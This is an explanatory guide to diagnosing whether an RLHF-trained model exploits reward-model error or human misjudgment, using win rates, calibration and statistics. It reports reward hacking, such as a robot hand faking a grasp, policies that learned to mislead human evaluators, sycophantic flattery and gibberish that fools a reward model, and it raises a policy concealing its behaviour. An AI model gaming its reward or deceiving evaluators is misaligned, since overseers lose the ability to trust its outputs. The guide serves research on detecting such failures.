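# How to tell whether a model trained on human feedback is exploiting reward-model error or human misjudgment

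## How human feedback trains a model and where errors enter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs. It suits tasks where people can recognize good work but could not write a rule for it, such as summarizing a text or giving advice. Developers used variants of the method to train ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, according to *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a post about a research paper on the method's weaknesses.

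A model trained on human feedback can learn behavior that earns reward without being good. The reward comes from a second model, called the reward model, which is trained on a sample of human judgments to predict how people would judge each output. Its prediction may be wrong, or it may correctly predict that people will approve of something bad. The score rises during training in both cases, so the rise doesn't show which error is responsible. A fix for one error can fail to help with the other, or make it worse.

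### From comparisons to a reward

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model through a great deal of trial and error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) studied video games and simulated robots, where training can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could grade. The researchers therefore asked people to compare pairs of clips one or two seconds long, trained a predictor on the answers, and used its predictions as the reward. People judged less than 1% of what the system did.

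The same scheme works on text. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models at OpenAI to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They showed hired labelers a post with two summaries and asked which was better.

One of the posts comes from a woman who dreads shopping for a wedding dress. Her mother left when she was 14, she fears breaking down in front of her future mother-in-law, and she cannot get her bridal party together. Summary A says she has doubts about trying on dresses and about the bridal party's ability to get things done. Summary B says only that she expects to turn into a "blubbering baby" and offend her mother-in-law. A covers more of the post but attributes to her a doubt about trying on dresses that she never expresses, while B is accurate but misses the point. Four labelers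 chose A and three chose B. Stiennon and colleagues picked this pair because it was hard, and most pairs went to a single labeler, but it gives a fair idea of the data. Their published dataset holds 64,832 comparisons.

The reward model learns from these choices. It takes a post and a summary and puts out one number, the score. Training adjusts it to make this quantity as small as possible:

$$\text{loss}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)\right]$$

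Here $x$ is the post, the two $y$'s are the summary the labeler chose and the one the labeler rejected, $r$ is the score, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all comparisons. The function $\sigma$ turns the gap between two scores into a probability. A gap of 0 means the reward model predicts an even split, a gap of 1 means it gives the higher-scoring summary a 73% chance of being chosen, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. The negative logarithm turns the probability the reward model gave the labeler's actual choice into a penalty, which is 0.13 if that probability was 88% and 2.13 if it was 12%. For the wedding post, where A got four votes and B got three, the average penalty is lowest when A scores about 0.29 above B.

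This formula does not include whether a summary is accurate. Its only data are the labelers' choices, so a reward model that fits them perfectly will also reproduce any mistakes the labelers make consistently. Christiano and colleagues allowed for some human error by having their predictor assume a 10% chance that a person had answered at random. This accounts for occasional slips, but not for an error that most labelers make in the same direction, because the reward model cannot distinguish such an error from a preference.

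### From the reward to a policy

The model that writes the summaries is the policy. It starts out as a language model that imitates human-written summaries. It then writes summaries of its own, the reward model scores them, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. The full reward in the work of Stiennon and colleagues has two terms:

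$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

The first term is the reward model's score. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. It compares the probability that the current policy $\pi$ gives to a summary with the probability that the starting model $\pi_0$ gave it. If training has made the summary more probable, the logarithm is positive and the penalty lowers the reward. Averaged over the policy's own summaries, the logarithm equals the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the starting model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

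Stiennon and colleagues set $\beta$ at 0.05 for their larger model (6.7 billion parameters), which ended at a KL divergence of 14, so the penalty averaged 0.7. A score gap of that size corresponds to a prediction that labelers will prefer the higher-scoring summary two times out of three, so the penalty was large enough to matter but not prohibitive.

They give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing into one way of writing, and it keeps outputs close to those the reward model saw during training. The reward model's scores are unreliable on outputs unlike its training examples (off-distribution outputs), so the penalty offers some protection against the reward model's errors. It offers much less protection against labelers' mistakes, since people can misjudge ordinary summaries that the starting model would have written.

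Best-of-n also uses a reward model, but without training the policy. It draws n outputs from the starting model, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. The KL divergence from the starting model is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 3.2 for n = 64 and 5.2 for n = 512. Best-of-n is wasteful, but it is simple, and a researcher can optimize harder against the reward model just by increasing n. Stiennon and colleagues found that at the same average score, labelers judged best-of-n and PPO summaries to be of similar quality, even though PPO had moved further from the starting model. A given KL divergence therefore does not mean the same thing under both methods.

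### When the score stops tracking quality

Over-optimization is training past the point where a higher reward-model score still means a better output. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones, judged by the same measure. An over-optimized policy improves on the training measure even on new examples, but that measure no longer matches the goal.

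Stiennon and colleagues produced the effect deliberately. They trained a series of policies against an earlier version of their reward model, with weaker and weaker KL penalties, and asked labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, the labelers' approval fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores became negatively correlated with their preferences. At a KL divergence of 250, the policy's summary of a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Its summaries of unrelated posts also repeated features such as triple question marks, the phrase "negatively effecting" and closing pleas like "pls halp". The summaries still conveyed the rough gist of each post, which may partly explain why the reward model's scores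 for them were so wrong.

This experiment measured quality by labelers' judgments, so it could only detect where the reward model disagreed with them. If some style of summary had misled the labelers, their approval would have kept rising with the reward model's score.

### One error of each kind

The gymnastics summary is a case of reward-model error because the reward model scored it highly but people disliked it. Feeding the reward model odd inputs can also reveal such errors, without training anything. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model, for instance, scored a post's title written twice above the same title written once in about 42% of pairs, though the repetition adds no information.

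The standard example of human misjudgment is older. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the work by Christiano and colleagues, describes a simulated robot hand trained to grasp an object. Human evaluators watched clips and picked the better one. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* explains that the evaluators had a single viewing angle, from which they couldn't tell a real grasp from a hand blocking the view. A reward model that scored these clips highly was predicting the evaluators' choices well. OpenAI published the case as a paragraph and a short animation, with no figures on how often people were fooled, so it is more useful as an illustration than as a measurement.

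In the robot hand example, the behavior fools the evaluators, whose error also supplied the reward that taught it. But a behavior can also fool people whose errors played no part in teaching it. Suppose a reward model mistakenly overrates long summaries, and the policy learns to write them. People who later see those summaries may also be impressed by the length, but their judgments didn't teach the policy to write that way, so correcting those judgments would leave the reward model's error in place.

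### Why the answer decides the remedy

Lambert's textbook lists verbose, confident-sounding answers among the familiar results of over-optimization, but Lambert says that which training errors lead to such failures is still an open research question. The answer matters to a developer with such a model because correcting reward-model error and correcting human misjudgment require spending money on different things.

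If the reward model is at fault, the labels are sound and the developer needs more of them, newer ones, or a better model of them. The clearest example is a test on the game of Pong, in which Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training. A program answered them using the true game score, so misjudgment was impossible. Even so, the trained player sometimes learned only to avoid losing points and not to win any, which led to endless volleys. The early clips had taught the reward model only part of what the game rewards. Collecting comparisons throughout training, on whatever the player was currently doing, fixed the problem.

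Collecting more comparisons improves a reward model only modestly. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1%, while doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8%. It also matters which outputs the labels cover, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still recommends repeated rounds of data collection for policies that produce unusual outputs. Developers can also average the scores of several reward models, so that an error specific to one model has less effect on the policy's reward. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which shares its main title with Lambert's book, describes averaging as a practical mitigation.

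None of this would have helped with the robot hand, because evaluators shown more clips from the same camera would have kept approving the same trick. OpenAI's researchers fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines into the scene so that the evaluators could judge depth.

Extra labels can entrench an error that labelers share. Suppose 70% of labelers prefer a fluent summary containing a false claim to a plainer, correct one. The reward model's loss is then lowest when it scores the false summary about 0.85 higher, and more labels only make the estimate of that gap more precise. A majority vote of three labelers, a common way to clean up noisy data, would pick the false summary 78% of the time. Voting helps when labelers err at random. Stiennon and colleagues saw agreement with the researchers rise from 72% to 77% when they pooled three labels. To correct a shared error, the developer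 needs different labelers, or the same ones with more time, better information or assistance.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI compared two policies trained to summarize text. They trained one policy's reward model only on the starting model's outputs, and kept retraining the other's on fresh labels. Labelers preferred the second policy's summaries of Reddit posts 71% of the time, so fresh labels worked as a remedy for reward-model error. But the resulting policies mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that the labeling encouraged this. The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but did not tell them to penalize copying, and some labelers may have treated copied text as a quick sign that a summary was accurate. Labelers preferred these summaries to human-written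 ones, so fresh labels from the same people could not have exposed the problem.

For the 2020 study, Stiennon and colleagues changed how summaries were judged. They trained their labelers, answered questions in a shared chat room, gave regular feedback, and had labelers write down what they took each summary to mean before seeing the post. Labelers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time on a test set, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%). In 2019, labelers had chosen the same summary as researchers from a set of four Reddit summaries 46% of the time, while researchers had agreed with each other about 60% of the time. The later models were also much larger and the training differed in other ways, so the improvement in the summaries cannot be attributed to better judging alone.

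## Defining reward-model error and human misjudgment so they can be measured

Separating reward-model error from human misjudgment requires three evaluations of the same policy: one from the reward model, one from the labelers, and one reliable enough to treat as correct. If the reward model rates the policy higher than the labelers do, the reward model is predicting their judgments badly. If the labelers rate it higher than the correct evaluation does, the labelers are judging badly. Expressing all three evaluations as win rates puts them on the same scale, so a researcher can measure each error by subtracting one rate from another.

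### Three win rates and two gaps

The researcher takes prompts not used in training and samples two outputs for each, one from the optimized policy and one from the starting model. The win rate is the percentage of these pairs in which a judge prefers the optimized policy's output. At 50%, the judge sees no overall improvement.

The predicted win rate comes from the reward model. The gap between two scores gives a probability that a labeler will choose the optimized output, and the predicted win rate is the mean of those probabilities over all $N$ pairs:

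$$W_{\text{RM}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i)-r(x_i,y_i^0)\big)$$

Here $y_i$ is the optimized policy's output for prompt $x_i$ and $y_i^0$ is the starting model's. The labeler win rate $W_{\text{L}}$ is the share of pairs in which people choose $y_i$. The gold win rate $W_{\text{G}}$ is the share in which gold labels favor $y_i$, a gold label being a judgment that a study treats as correct because it comes from experts, a known answer or a thorough test. Two subtractions then define the reward-model gap and the human gap:

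$$G_{\text{RM}} = W_{\text{RM}} - W_{\text{L}} \qquad\qquad G_{\text{H}} = W_{\text{L}} - W_{\text{G}}$$

The gaps add up to $W_{\text{RM}} - W_{\text{G}}$, the full amount by which the reward model overstates the improvement.

$W_{\text{L}}$ should come from new judges working under the same instructions and time limits as the labelers who trained the reward model. If the new judges get twice as long per pair, they will catch mistakes that the original labelers would have missed, and some human misjudgment will be counted in the reward-model gap.

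Counting the pairs in which the reward model gives the optimized output the higher score can badly overstate the reward model's error. Suppose every optimized output scores 0.2 above its rival. The reward model then ranks the optimized output first in 100% of pairs, but with a gap of 0.2 it predicts that labelers will choose that output only 55% of the time. If they do, the prediction was right, yet the count would show a 45-point error.

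The probabilities depend only on differences between scores, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change them. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, shifted their scores so that human-written summaries averaged 0. Dividing the scores by their spread does change the probabilities, so a researcher has to undo it before calculating them. The researcher also has to leave out the KL penalty, which was never part of the prediction about labelers.

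The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists the comparison behind the reward-model gap as a standard metric called calibration error. The closest published match to all three measurements is in Wen, Zhong and colleagues' *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They distinguish the reward used in training, the ratings of people working under a time limit, and an "oracle" reward for what the developer wants, such as a correct answer. They measured how often people approved of individual outputs before and after training, and how often those outputs were correct.

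*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the word "gold" differently. It reports a gap between "proxy" and "gold" scores, but its gold score comes from another reward model, which stands in for people. That gap corresponds to $G_{\text{RM}}$. The set-up has no human gap because it has no separate measure of the truth to compare with the simulated human judgments.

### A worked example

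In a hypothetical example, a researcher collects 400 pairs. The reward model predicts that the optimized policy will win 90% of them, labelers choose its output in 70% (280 pairs), and gold labels favor it in 55% (220 pairs). The reward-model gap is 20 points (90 − 70) and the human gap is 15 (70 − 55). The policy has improved a little at most, much less than people believe.

With only 400 pairs, some of this could be luck. The standard error measures how far a rate typically lands from the value that an unlimited supply of pairs would give. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for a rate $p$ as $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. That is 2.3 points for the labelers' 70% and 2.5 points for the gold 55%. If the labelers and the gold judges saw separate samples of 400 pairs, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the squares:

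$$\sqrt{2.3^2 + 2.5^2} \approx 3.4 \text{ points}$$

The human gap of 15 points is about 4.4 times its standard error, so chance is a poor explanation for it. The size of the gap is still quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8 to 22 points.

If both groups judge the same 400 pairs, their answers tend to rise and fall together, because some optimized outputs are plainly better and others plainly worse. Miller's formula for this case subtracts the shared part:

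$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{SE_{\text{L}}^2 + SE_{\text{G}}^2 - 2\,SE_{\text{L}}\,SE_{\text{G}}\,\text{Corr}}$$

Suppose the two groups agree on 300 pairs. Of the other 100, the labelers choose the optimized output in 80 and the gold labels favor it in 20. The correlation is then 0.50, the standard error falls to 2.4 points, and the same 15-point gap is 6.3 standard errors.

Comparing human and gold labels on the same pairs also shows where people go wrong. By the gold labels, the starting model's output was better in 180 pairs, and labelers wrongly chose the optimized output in 80 of those, or 44%. In the 220 pairs where the optimized output was better, they wrongly rejected it only 9% of the time. Careless labelers would err about equally often in both directions, but these labelers err mostly in the policy's favor, and the researcher can now read the 80 outputs they wrongly chose. The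 gap alone doesn't show this because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out, so 60 mistakes each way would produce a gap of zero.

These standard errors assume 400 independent pairs. If the pairs are four from each of 100 posts, the effective sample is smaller. It also shrinks when a few labelers judge most of the pairs. Miller recomputed the standard error for a reading-comprehension test with many questions per passage and found it to be three times the naive value. Tripling the 3.4 points in the example would leave the human gap at 1.5 standard errors, which is weak evidence. Drawing several outputs per prompt and averaging reduces the noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) estimates that, on a coding test of 164 problems, averaging repeated answers cuts the standard error of a paired comparison from about 4 points to between 1 and 2.

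### Subtracting the gaps found on ordinary outputs

People make careless choices on ordinary outputs too, and this moves win rates in a predictable way. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out how an imperfect judge distorts a measured rate. They had AI judges of right and wrong answers in mind, but Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, notes that the same formula holds for win rates, and nothing in the algebra depends on the judge being a machine. For a labeler who picks the worse output with probability $e$, whichever output that is, the formula reduces to:

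$$W_{\text{L}} = (1-2e)\,W_{\text{G}} + e$$

If human judgments are wrong at random 20% of the time, a policy that truly wins 80% of pairs appears to win 68%, and one that truly wins 55% appears to win 53%. Random error pulls every win rate toward 50%, so it produces a negative human gap for a policy that has really improved. This can hide some cases where the policy fooled the evaluators.

Random error in the gold labels does the opposite. If a policy truly wins 80% of pairs and labelers never err, gold labels that are wrong 20% of the time will lower the measured win rate to 68%, creating a 12-point human gap without any human misjudgment. In the worked example, gold labels would have to be wrong in 37.5% of pairs to turn a true 70% into 55%. A researcher who knows the gold labels are more accurate than that can rule out this explanation.

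Both distortions can be corrected by measuring the same gaps on baseline pairs, in which neither output comes from an optimized policy, and subtracting them. The two outputs in a baseline pair need to come from sources of different quality. If both came from the same starting model, all three win rates would be 50% and both gaps zero, however poor the judges. That comparison is still a useful null test, because a result far from 50% exposes a fault in the procedure. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a test, adopted from an earlier instrument that also used positive controls, which are cases with a known difference. Baseline pairs resemble the positive controls and could, for instance, compare the starting model with a smaller one. Stiennon and colleagues made pairs with a real difference by having labelers improve summaries through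 small edits. Other evaluators then preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time.

Suppose the baseline pairs in the example have a predicted win rate of 58%, a labeler win rate of 53% and a gold win rate of 55%. The baseline gaps are then 5 points for the reward model and −2 for people. Subtracting them leaves gaps of 15 points for the reward model and 17 for people, so the reward model no longer looks like the larger problem. Subtraction also adds noise. With 400 baseline pairs and independent samples throughout, it raises the standard error of the human gap from 3.4 to 4.9 points.

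The baseline's gold win rate should be close to that of the optimized pairs. If the baseline had been an easy contrast, with a gold win rate of 80% and a labeler win rate of 68%, its human gap would have been −12. Subtracting that gap would have given 27 points, even though the labelers' error rate is 20% in both baselines. If no close match is available, the researcher can estimate $e$ from the baseline and use the formula to predict the win rate that merely careless labelers would have reported on the optimized pairs.

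Either method assumes that people err as often on optimized outputs as on ordinary ones. Fiedler shows that a similar assumption can fail badly with AI judges. One judge was much better than chance at marking biology answers from one model but barely better than chance on answers from another. In one comparison, a correction that used the same error rates for both models gave a confident lead to the model that was truly behind. Optimized outputs may well be harder to judge, but extra random error only pulls the labelers' rate closer to 50%, so it can't explain why they report 70% when the truth is 55%.

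The causes of labelers' errors may also change over a working day. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether changes in a rater's state during annotation systematically distort labels, and whether the reward model then learns the distortion. If labelers judge all the baseline pairs in the morning and all the optimized pairs when they are tired, the effect of fatigue will appear in the subtraction as an effect of training. Mixing the two kinds of pairs in every session avoids this.

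### What each pattern supports

In the table, "up" means clearly above 50%, "flat" means close to it and "down" means clearly below.

| Reward model | Labelers | Gold labels | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Up | Real improvement. The size of the gaps shows how much of the apparent gain is false. |
| Up | Flat or down | Flat or down | Reward-model error. People do not fall for what the reward model rewards. |
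| Up | Up by as much | Flat or down | Human misjudgment. The reward model predicts people well, and the outputs fool them. |
| Up | Up by less | Flat, or up by less still | Both errors, as in the worked example. |
| Up | Flat or down | Up | Two errors that cancel. Labelers undervalue a real improvement, and the reward model fails to copy their mistake. |
| Flat or down | Up | Up | Reward-model error in the other direction. The reward model underrates outputs that people rightly prefer. |

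Every column is needed to tell the two errors apart. Without gold labels, human misjudgment looks exactly like success, because the reward model and the labelers both approve. A high predicted win rate with a flat gold win rate could mean either error if there are no labeler judgments. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a practical handbook, recommends treating a rising reward-model score with a flat win rate as "reward hacking, not real improvement". Its win rate comes from an AI judge that compares outputs on at least 500 prompts. Such a judge may detect tricks that fool people, or miss tricks that people notice, so the flat win rate shows that something is wrong but not whether labelers would have approved.

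A reward-model gap also isn't always harmful. When labelers undervalue a real improvement, a reward model that rates it higher than they do helps the policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) makes the related point that some departures from the true reward are harmless or even helpful to the policy's learning. Its measures of reward-model accuracy weight mistakes by how much harm they do. These measures usually tracked the trained model's performance better than plain accuracy did, though the correlation could still be weak.

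The table's diagnoses concern the current outputs. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn against inferring causes from symptoms. They discuss four published categories of ways a measure can fail under optimization, and ask for evidence of the mechanism before anyone assigns a failure to a category.

### Whom the outputs fool and whose error supplied the reward

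At least two histories could have produced the same three win rates in the worked example. In the first, raised earlier, the reward model wrongly overrates long summaries. The original labelers made no mistakes, since the longer of two ordinary summaries usually was better, but new labelers often mistake the policy's padding for thoroughness. In the second, the original labelers often preferred padded summaries to concise ones that were better, and the reward model learned and exaggerated this preference.

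In both histories the outputs now fool people, and the human gap measures by how much, but the reward came from people's errors only in the second. The win rates show whom the outputs fool, but not whether the policy learned to write them from reward-model error or human misjudgment. Determining that takes evidence about the training, from the original labels or from retraining with one component changed.

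In the first history, collecting new labels on the policy's own outputs, the usual remedy for reward-model error, can backfire. If the same sort of people supply them, the new labels will contain the mistake that the old ones lacked. The reward model's prediction would fall from 90% toward the labelers' 70% and stay well above 55%. This would close the reward-model gap but leave the human gap, and from then on the reward would come from human misjudgment.

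Wen and colleagues ran an experiment in which the two questions clearly have different answers. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write programs. They had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest of the tests that came with the problem. After training, human evaluators, who had ten minutes per program and could run it, approved of programs 14.3 percentage points more often, but correctness, judged by the full set of tests, barely rose. Because this compares the policy before and after training, almost all of the 14.3 points is growth in the human gap.

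The reward in this case came from a rule that was too easy to satisfy, not from people mistakenly approving programs. The case still looks like human misjudgment in the table, because reward and human approval rose while the gold score stayed flat. The researchers had chosen the rule to resemble the way people check code, after a pilot study in which evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Its results correlated with the evaluators' ratings at 0.59, almost as well as those ratings correlated with each other (0.63). A program that exploits the rule is therefore likely to fool a person too. Wen and colleagues expected the same of learned reward models, because if people are susceptible to rhetoric, a reward model trained on their choices may be too, and a policy that exploits the reward model will also mislead people.

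### Three ways for RLHF to fail

The question of whose error supplied the reward also underlies a split proposed in an online discussion in 2023. The research organization FAR.AI had published *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), which argues that AI systems will exploit weaknesses in the helper systems that train or check them, reward models included. Gleave, defending the post, divided failures of RLHF into three kinds:

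- Labelers reward the wrong thing, for example because the policy fools them.
- The reward model fails to predict the labelers' judgment and so rewards the wrong thing.
- Training produces a policy that is capable enough to be dangerous and is pursuing something other than the reward.

The last kind falls outside the two gaps, and this method cannot rule it out. A policy with aims of its own could produce excellent outputs throughout a test, and all three win rates would show a real improvement.

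Casper, Davies and colleagues made a similar division a few months later in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), separating problems with the human feedback, the reward model and the policy. They also divided human errors by whether better practice within RLHF could address them. They considered errors from haste, inattention or a poor view of the scene, as with the robot hand, to be tractable. The fundamental limitations were that people judge difficult work badly even with full information and ample time, and that people can be misled. A human gap of 15 points could include either kind of error, and more time per pair would shrink only the part due to haste.

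In the discussion of *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, a commenter replying to Gleave objected to calling a reward model's failure to predict labelers "reward hacking". The commenter reserved the term for cases where the policy leads people to make wrong judgments, above all by tampering with what they see. On this view, a reward model that mispredicts people has just learned too little from its labels. Gleave instead applied the term to exploiting the reward model and not to fooling people, because the policy's reward is the reward model's score and people only supply data for training that model.

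The meaning of "reward hacking" has not settled since. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) applies the term to all cases and sorts them by what the policy exploits. It puts verbosity and flattery at one level, blind spots in reward models and AI judges at another, and camera-angle tricks and rewriting a program's tests at a third. A report that a model is "reward hacking" may therefore refer to either gap, and the reader has to check which things the researchers compared.

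The dispute over terms reflected a disagreement about how dangerous reward-model failures are. The commenter thought they were benign because they make the product worse, appear early since exploiting a reward model takes little skill, and give companies a strong commercial incentive to fix them by collecting new human judgments during training. Gleave doubted that anyone could collect judgments fast enough once a policy has to learn skills beyond those of people. Gleave also worried that, whichever error caused the wrong reward, developers who discover the bad behavior and penalize it may teach the policy to hide it better instead of removing it.

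As one safeguard, Gleave suggested training the policy against the current reward model, collecting human judgments of the result, then returning the policy to its earlier state and repeating the training with an updated reward model. The policy would then never keep what it had learned from a mistaken reward. However, this procedure offers no protection against bad outputs that people mistake for good ones.

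The commenter did name one way reward-model error might matter more, in that a model could learn to lie by "first practicing on the reward model", but did not think it a serious danger. Neither side cited an experiment on this. The programming result from Wen and colleagues is some evidence for Gleave's concern, because a policy trained only to satisfy an automatic rule became better at getting faulty programs past people. Wen and colleagues agree with the commenter that in the simpler case, where a policy exploits only the training reward, people can recognize the bad outputs and reject them.

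## Showing optimized outputs to new human judges

The reward-model gap is the easier of the two gaps to measure because it requires no gold labels, only people's judgments of the outputs that the reward model scores highly. A researcher can read a few dozen of these outputs in an afternoon, which is sometimes enough to settle the question. If it isn't, the next step is to have the optimized outputs judged by a fresh panel, meaning people whose judgments did not train the reward model.

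### Reading the highest-scoring outputs

The researcher samples outputs from the optimized policy and reads them in order of reward-model score, highest first. If ordinary readers immediately see that these outputs are bad, labelers would very probably have rated them poorly too, which suggests that the policy is exploiting reward-model error.

The over-optimized summaries from 2020 are of this sort. Stiennon and colleagues call them "clearly long, low quality, and full of idiosyncrasies". One of them, about a broken fridge, begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" The labelers' instructions put clarity near the top, so few labelers would probably choose this over a human-written summary.

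It helps to read many outputs side by side. Several of these summaries, including those about the fridge, a roommate's rent and a search for work, mention an attempted compromise, but the human-written summaries of the same posts do not. Someone who read only the fridge summary might assume the compromise came from the post.

Outputs with unusually high scores are a sensible place to start. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that the best summaries in the company's experiment had roughly the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of human-written ones. That threshold comes from one reward model, but scores far above those of good human work are suspect with any.

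An output can look plainly bad to new judges and still have pleased the original labelers if the two groups are in different positions. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI offered in ChatGPT, made it flatter users to an extreme degree. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a user who claimed to feel like a god and a prophet, and got the reply "You're stepping into something very big." Outsiders can see what is wrong with that reply, but Lambert notes that preference data can reinforce such agreement if it weights support and confidence too heavily relative to accuracy. People rating replies to their own messages may also like what a stranger finds absurd. The new judges should therefore see what the labelers saw and work from the same instructions.

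### Gibberish that reward models score highly

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, searched for bad outputs with high scores by training a language model to attack a reward model. The attacker writes a response, and a fixed substitution swaps its tokens for others, turning it into nonsense. The reward model scores the nonsense, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The attacker needs only the scores, not access to the reward model's internals.

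The main target ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models. The attacker's 800 test responses averaged a score of 43.78, while answers from GPT-5 (an OpenAI model from 2025) to the same 100 prompts averaged 17.48. Every response scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. When asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, the attacker produced repeated scraps of programming vocabulary, such as "BrowserAnimationModule", mixed with punctuation and fragments of several languages. This scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63. If those scores follow the usual training formula, the reward model predicted that labelers would choose GPT-5's story over the attacker's response about once in 500,000 comparisons.

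The high scores came from the search, not from a general tendency of the reward model to overrate strange text. Random tokens averaged −3.42 and never outscored a GPT-5 answer, and the attacker's own nonsense averaged −18.15 before training. A second reward model, built on a different language model, was also vulnerable, with 93% to 98% of responses outscoring GPT-5's.

In one version of the attack, cutting the responses from 2,048 tokens to 1,792 lowered the average score from above 30 to about 7. Rescoring shortened versions of an output can therefore help explain why it scores so well, since the opening alone may score very low.

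Zhang and colleagues report no human panel. They state that readers can recognize the text as gibberish, and their examples support this. The attack's implications for ordinary training are less clear. The substitution made the attacker start from nonsense, and no KL penalty kept it near normal language. A policy that starts as a competent writer and is penalized for drifting may never generate these sequences. The attack proves that a top-ranked reward model makes enormous errors, but a developer still has to show that a particular policy is exploiting one.

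### Choosing how hard to optimize

When the outputs look plausible, the researcher needs a panel to judge several policies trained against the same reward model at different strengths. Comparing them shows whether the reward-model gap grows with optimization, which a single policy can't show. The series should include the starting model and the version the developer plans to release.

The policies should be spaced by measured KL divergence, because the penalty coefficient predicts it poorly. Stiennon and colleagues trained the policies in the table's PPO rows from the same starting model against the same reward model. Halving the coefficient made the divergence five times as large.

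| Method | Setting | KL divergence from the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | β = 0.10 | 3.8 |
| PPO | β = 0.07 | 9.4 |
| PPO | β = 0.05 | 19.0 |
| Best-of-n | n = 8 | 1.2 |
| Best-of-n | n = 64 | 3.2 |
| Best-of-n | n = 512 | 5.2 |
| Best-of-n | n = 2,048 | 6.6 |

The best-of-n rows come from the formula given earlier. To derive it, rank the starting model's outputs by score and let $u$ be the fraction that score below a given output. For the best of n draws to land at $u$, one draw must land there and the other $n-1$ must fall below it. Best-of-n therefore makes that output $n u^{n-1}$ times as likely as before. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the outputs that best-of-n selects, for which $\log u$ averages $-1/n$:

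$$\text{KL} = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The argument assumes that the same output never turns up twice among the draws. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) show in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which earlier papers treated as exact, is an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most pick the better one every time, so the divergence is at most 0.69, but the formula gives 5.2 at n = 512 and keeps growing with n. They also prove that the error is at most $2n(n-1)$ times the probability of the most likely output. At n = 512, the error is therefore below 0.1 if no output has a probability above about 2 in 10 million. Free-form summaries probably meet this condition, though one-word answers certainly don't.

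Best-of-n covers only the low end of the divergence range. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* calculates that reaching a divergence of 10 would take an n of about 60,000. Best-of-n and PPO should also have separate curves, since PPO reaches a higher divergence for the same score.

One set of human judgments can serve for many values of n, using an estimator that OpenAI describes. The researcher draws $N$ outputs for a prompt, has people judge all of them, and ranks them by reward-model score from worst ($i = 1$) to best ($i = N$). If someone picked n of them at random, the output ranked $i$ would be the best of the pick with probability

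$$w_i = \binom{i-1}{n-1}\Big/\binom{N}{n}$$

Averaging the human judgments with these weights estimates how people would rate best-of-n. With five outputs and n = 2, the weights from worst to best are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Sixteen judged outputs per prompt give an estimate for every n up to 16.

Best-of-n sampling is another reason to calculate the predicted win rate from score gaps rather than from how often one output scores higher. Beirami and colleagues show that a best-of-n output outscores a fresh draw from the starting model at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, and close to that often when ties are rare. For n = 64 the limit is 98.5%, and a reward model that scored outputs at random would also reach it.

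### Running the panel

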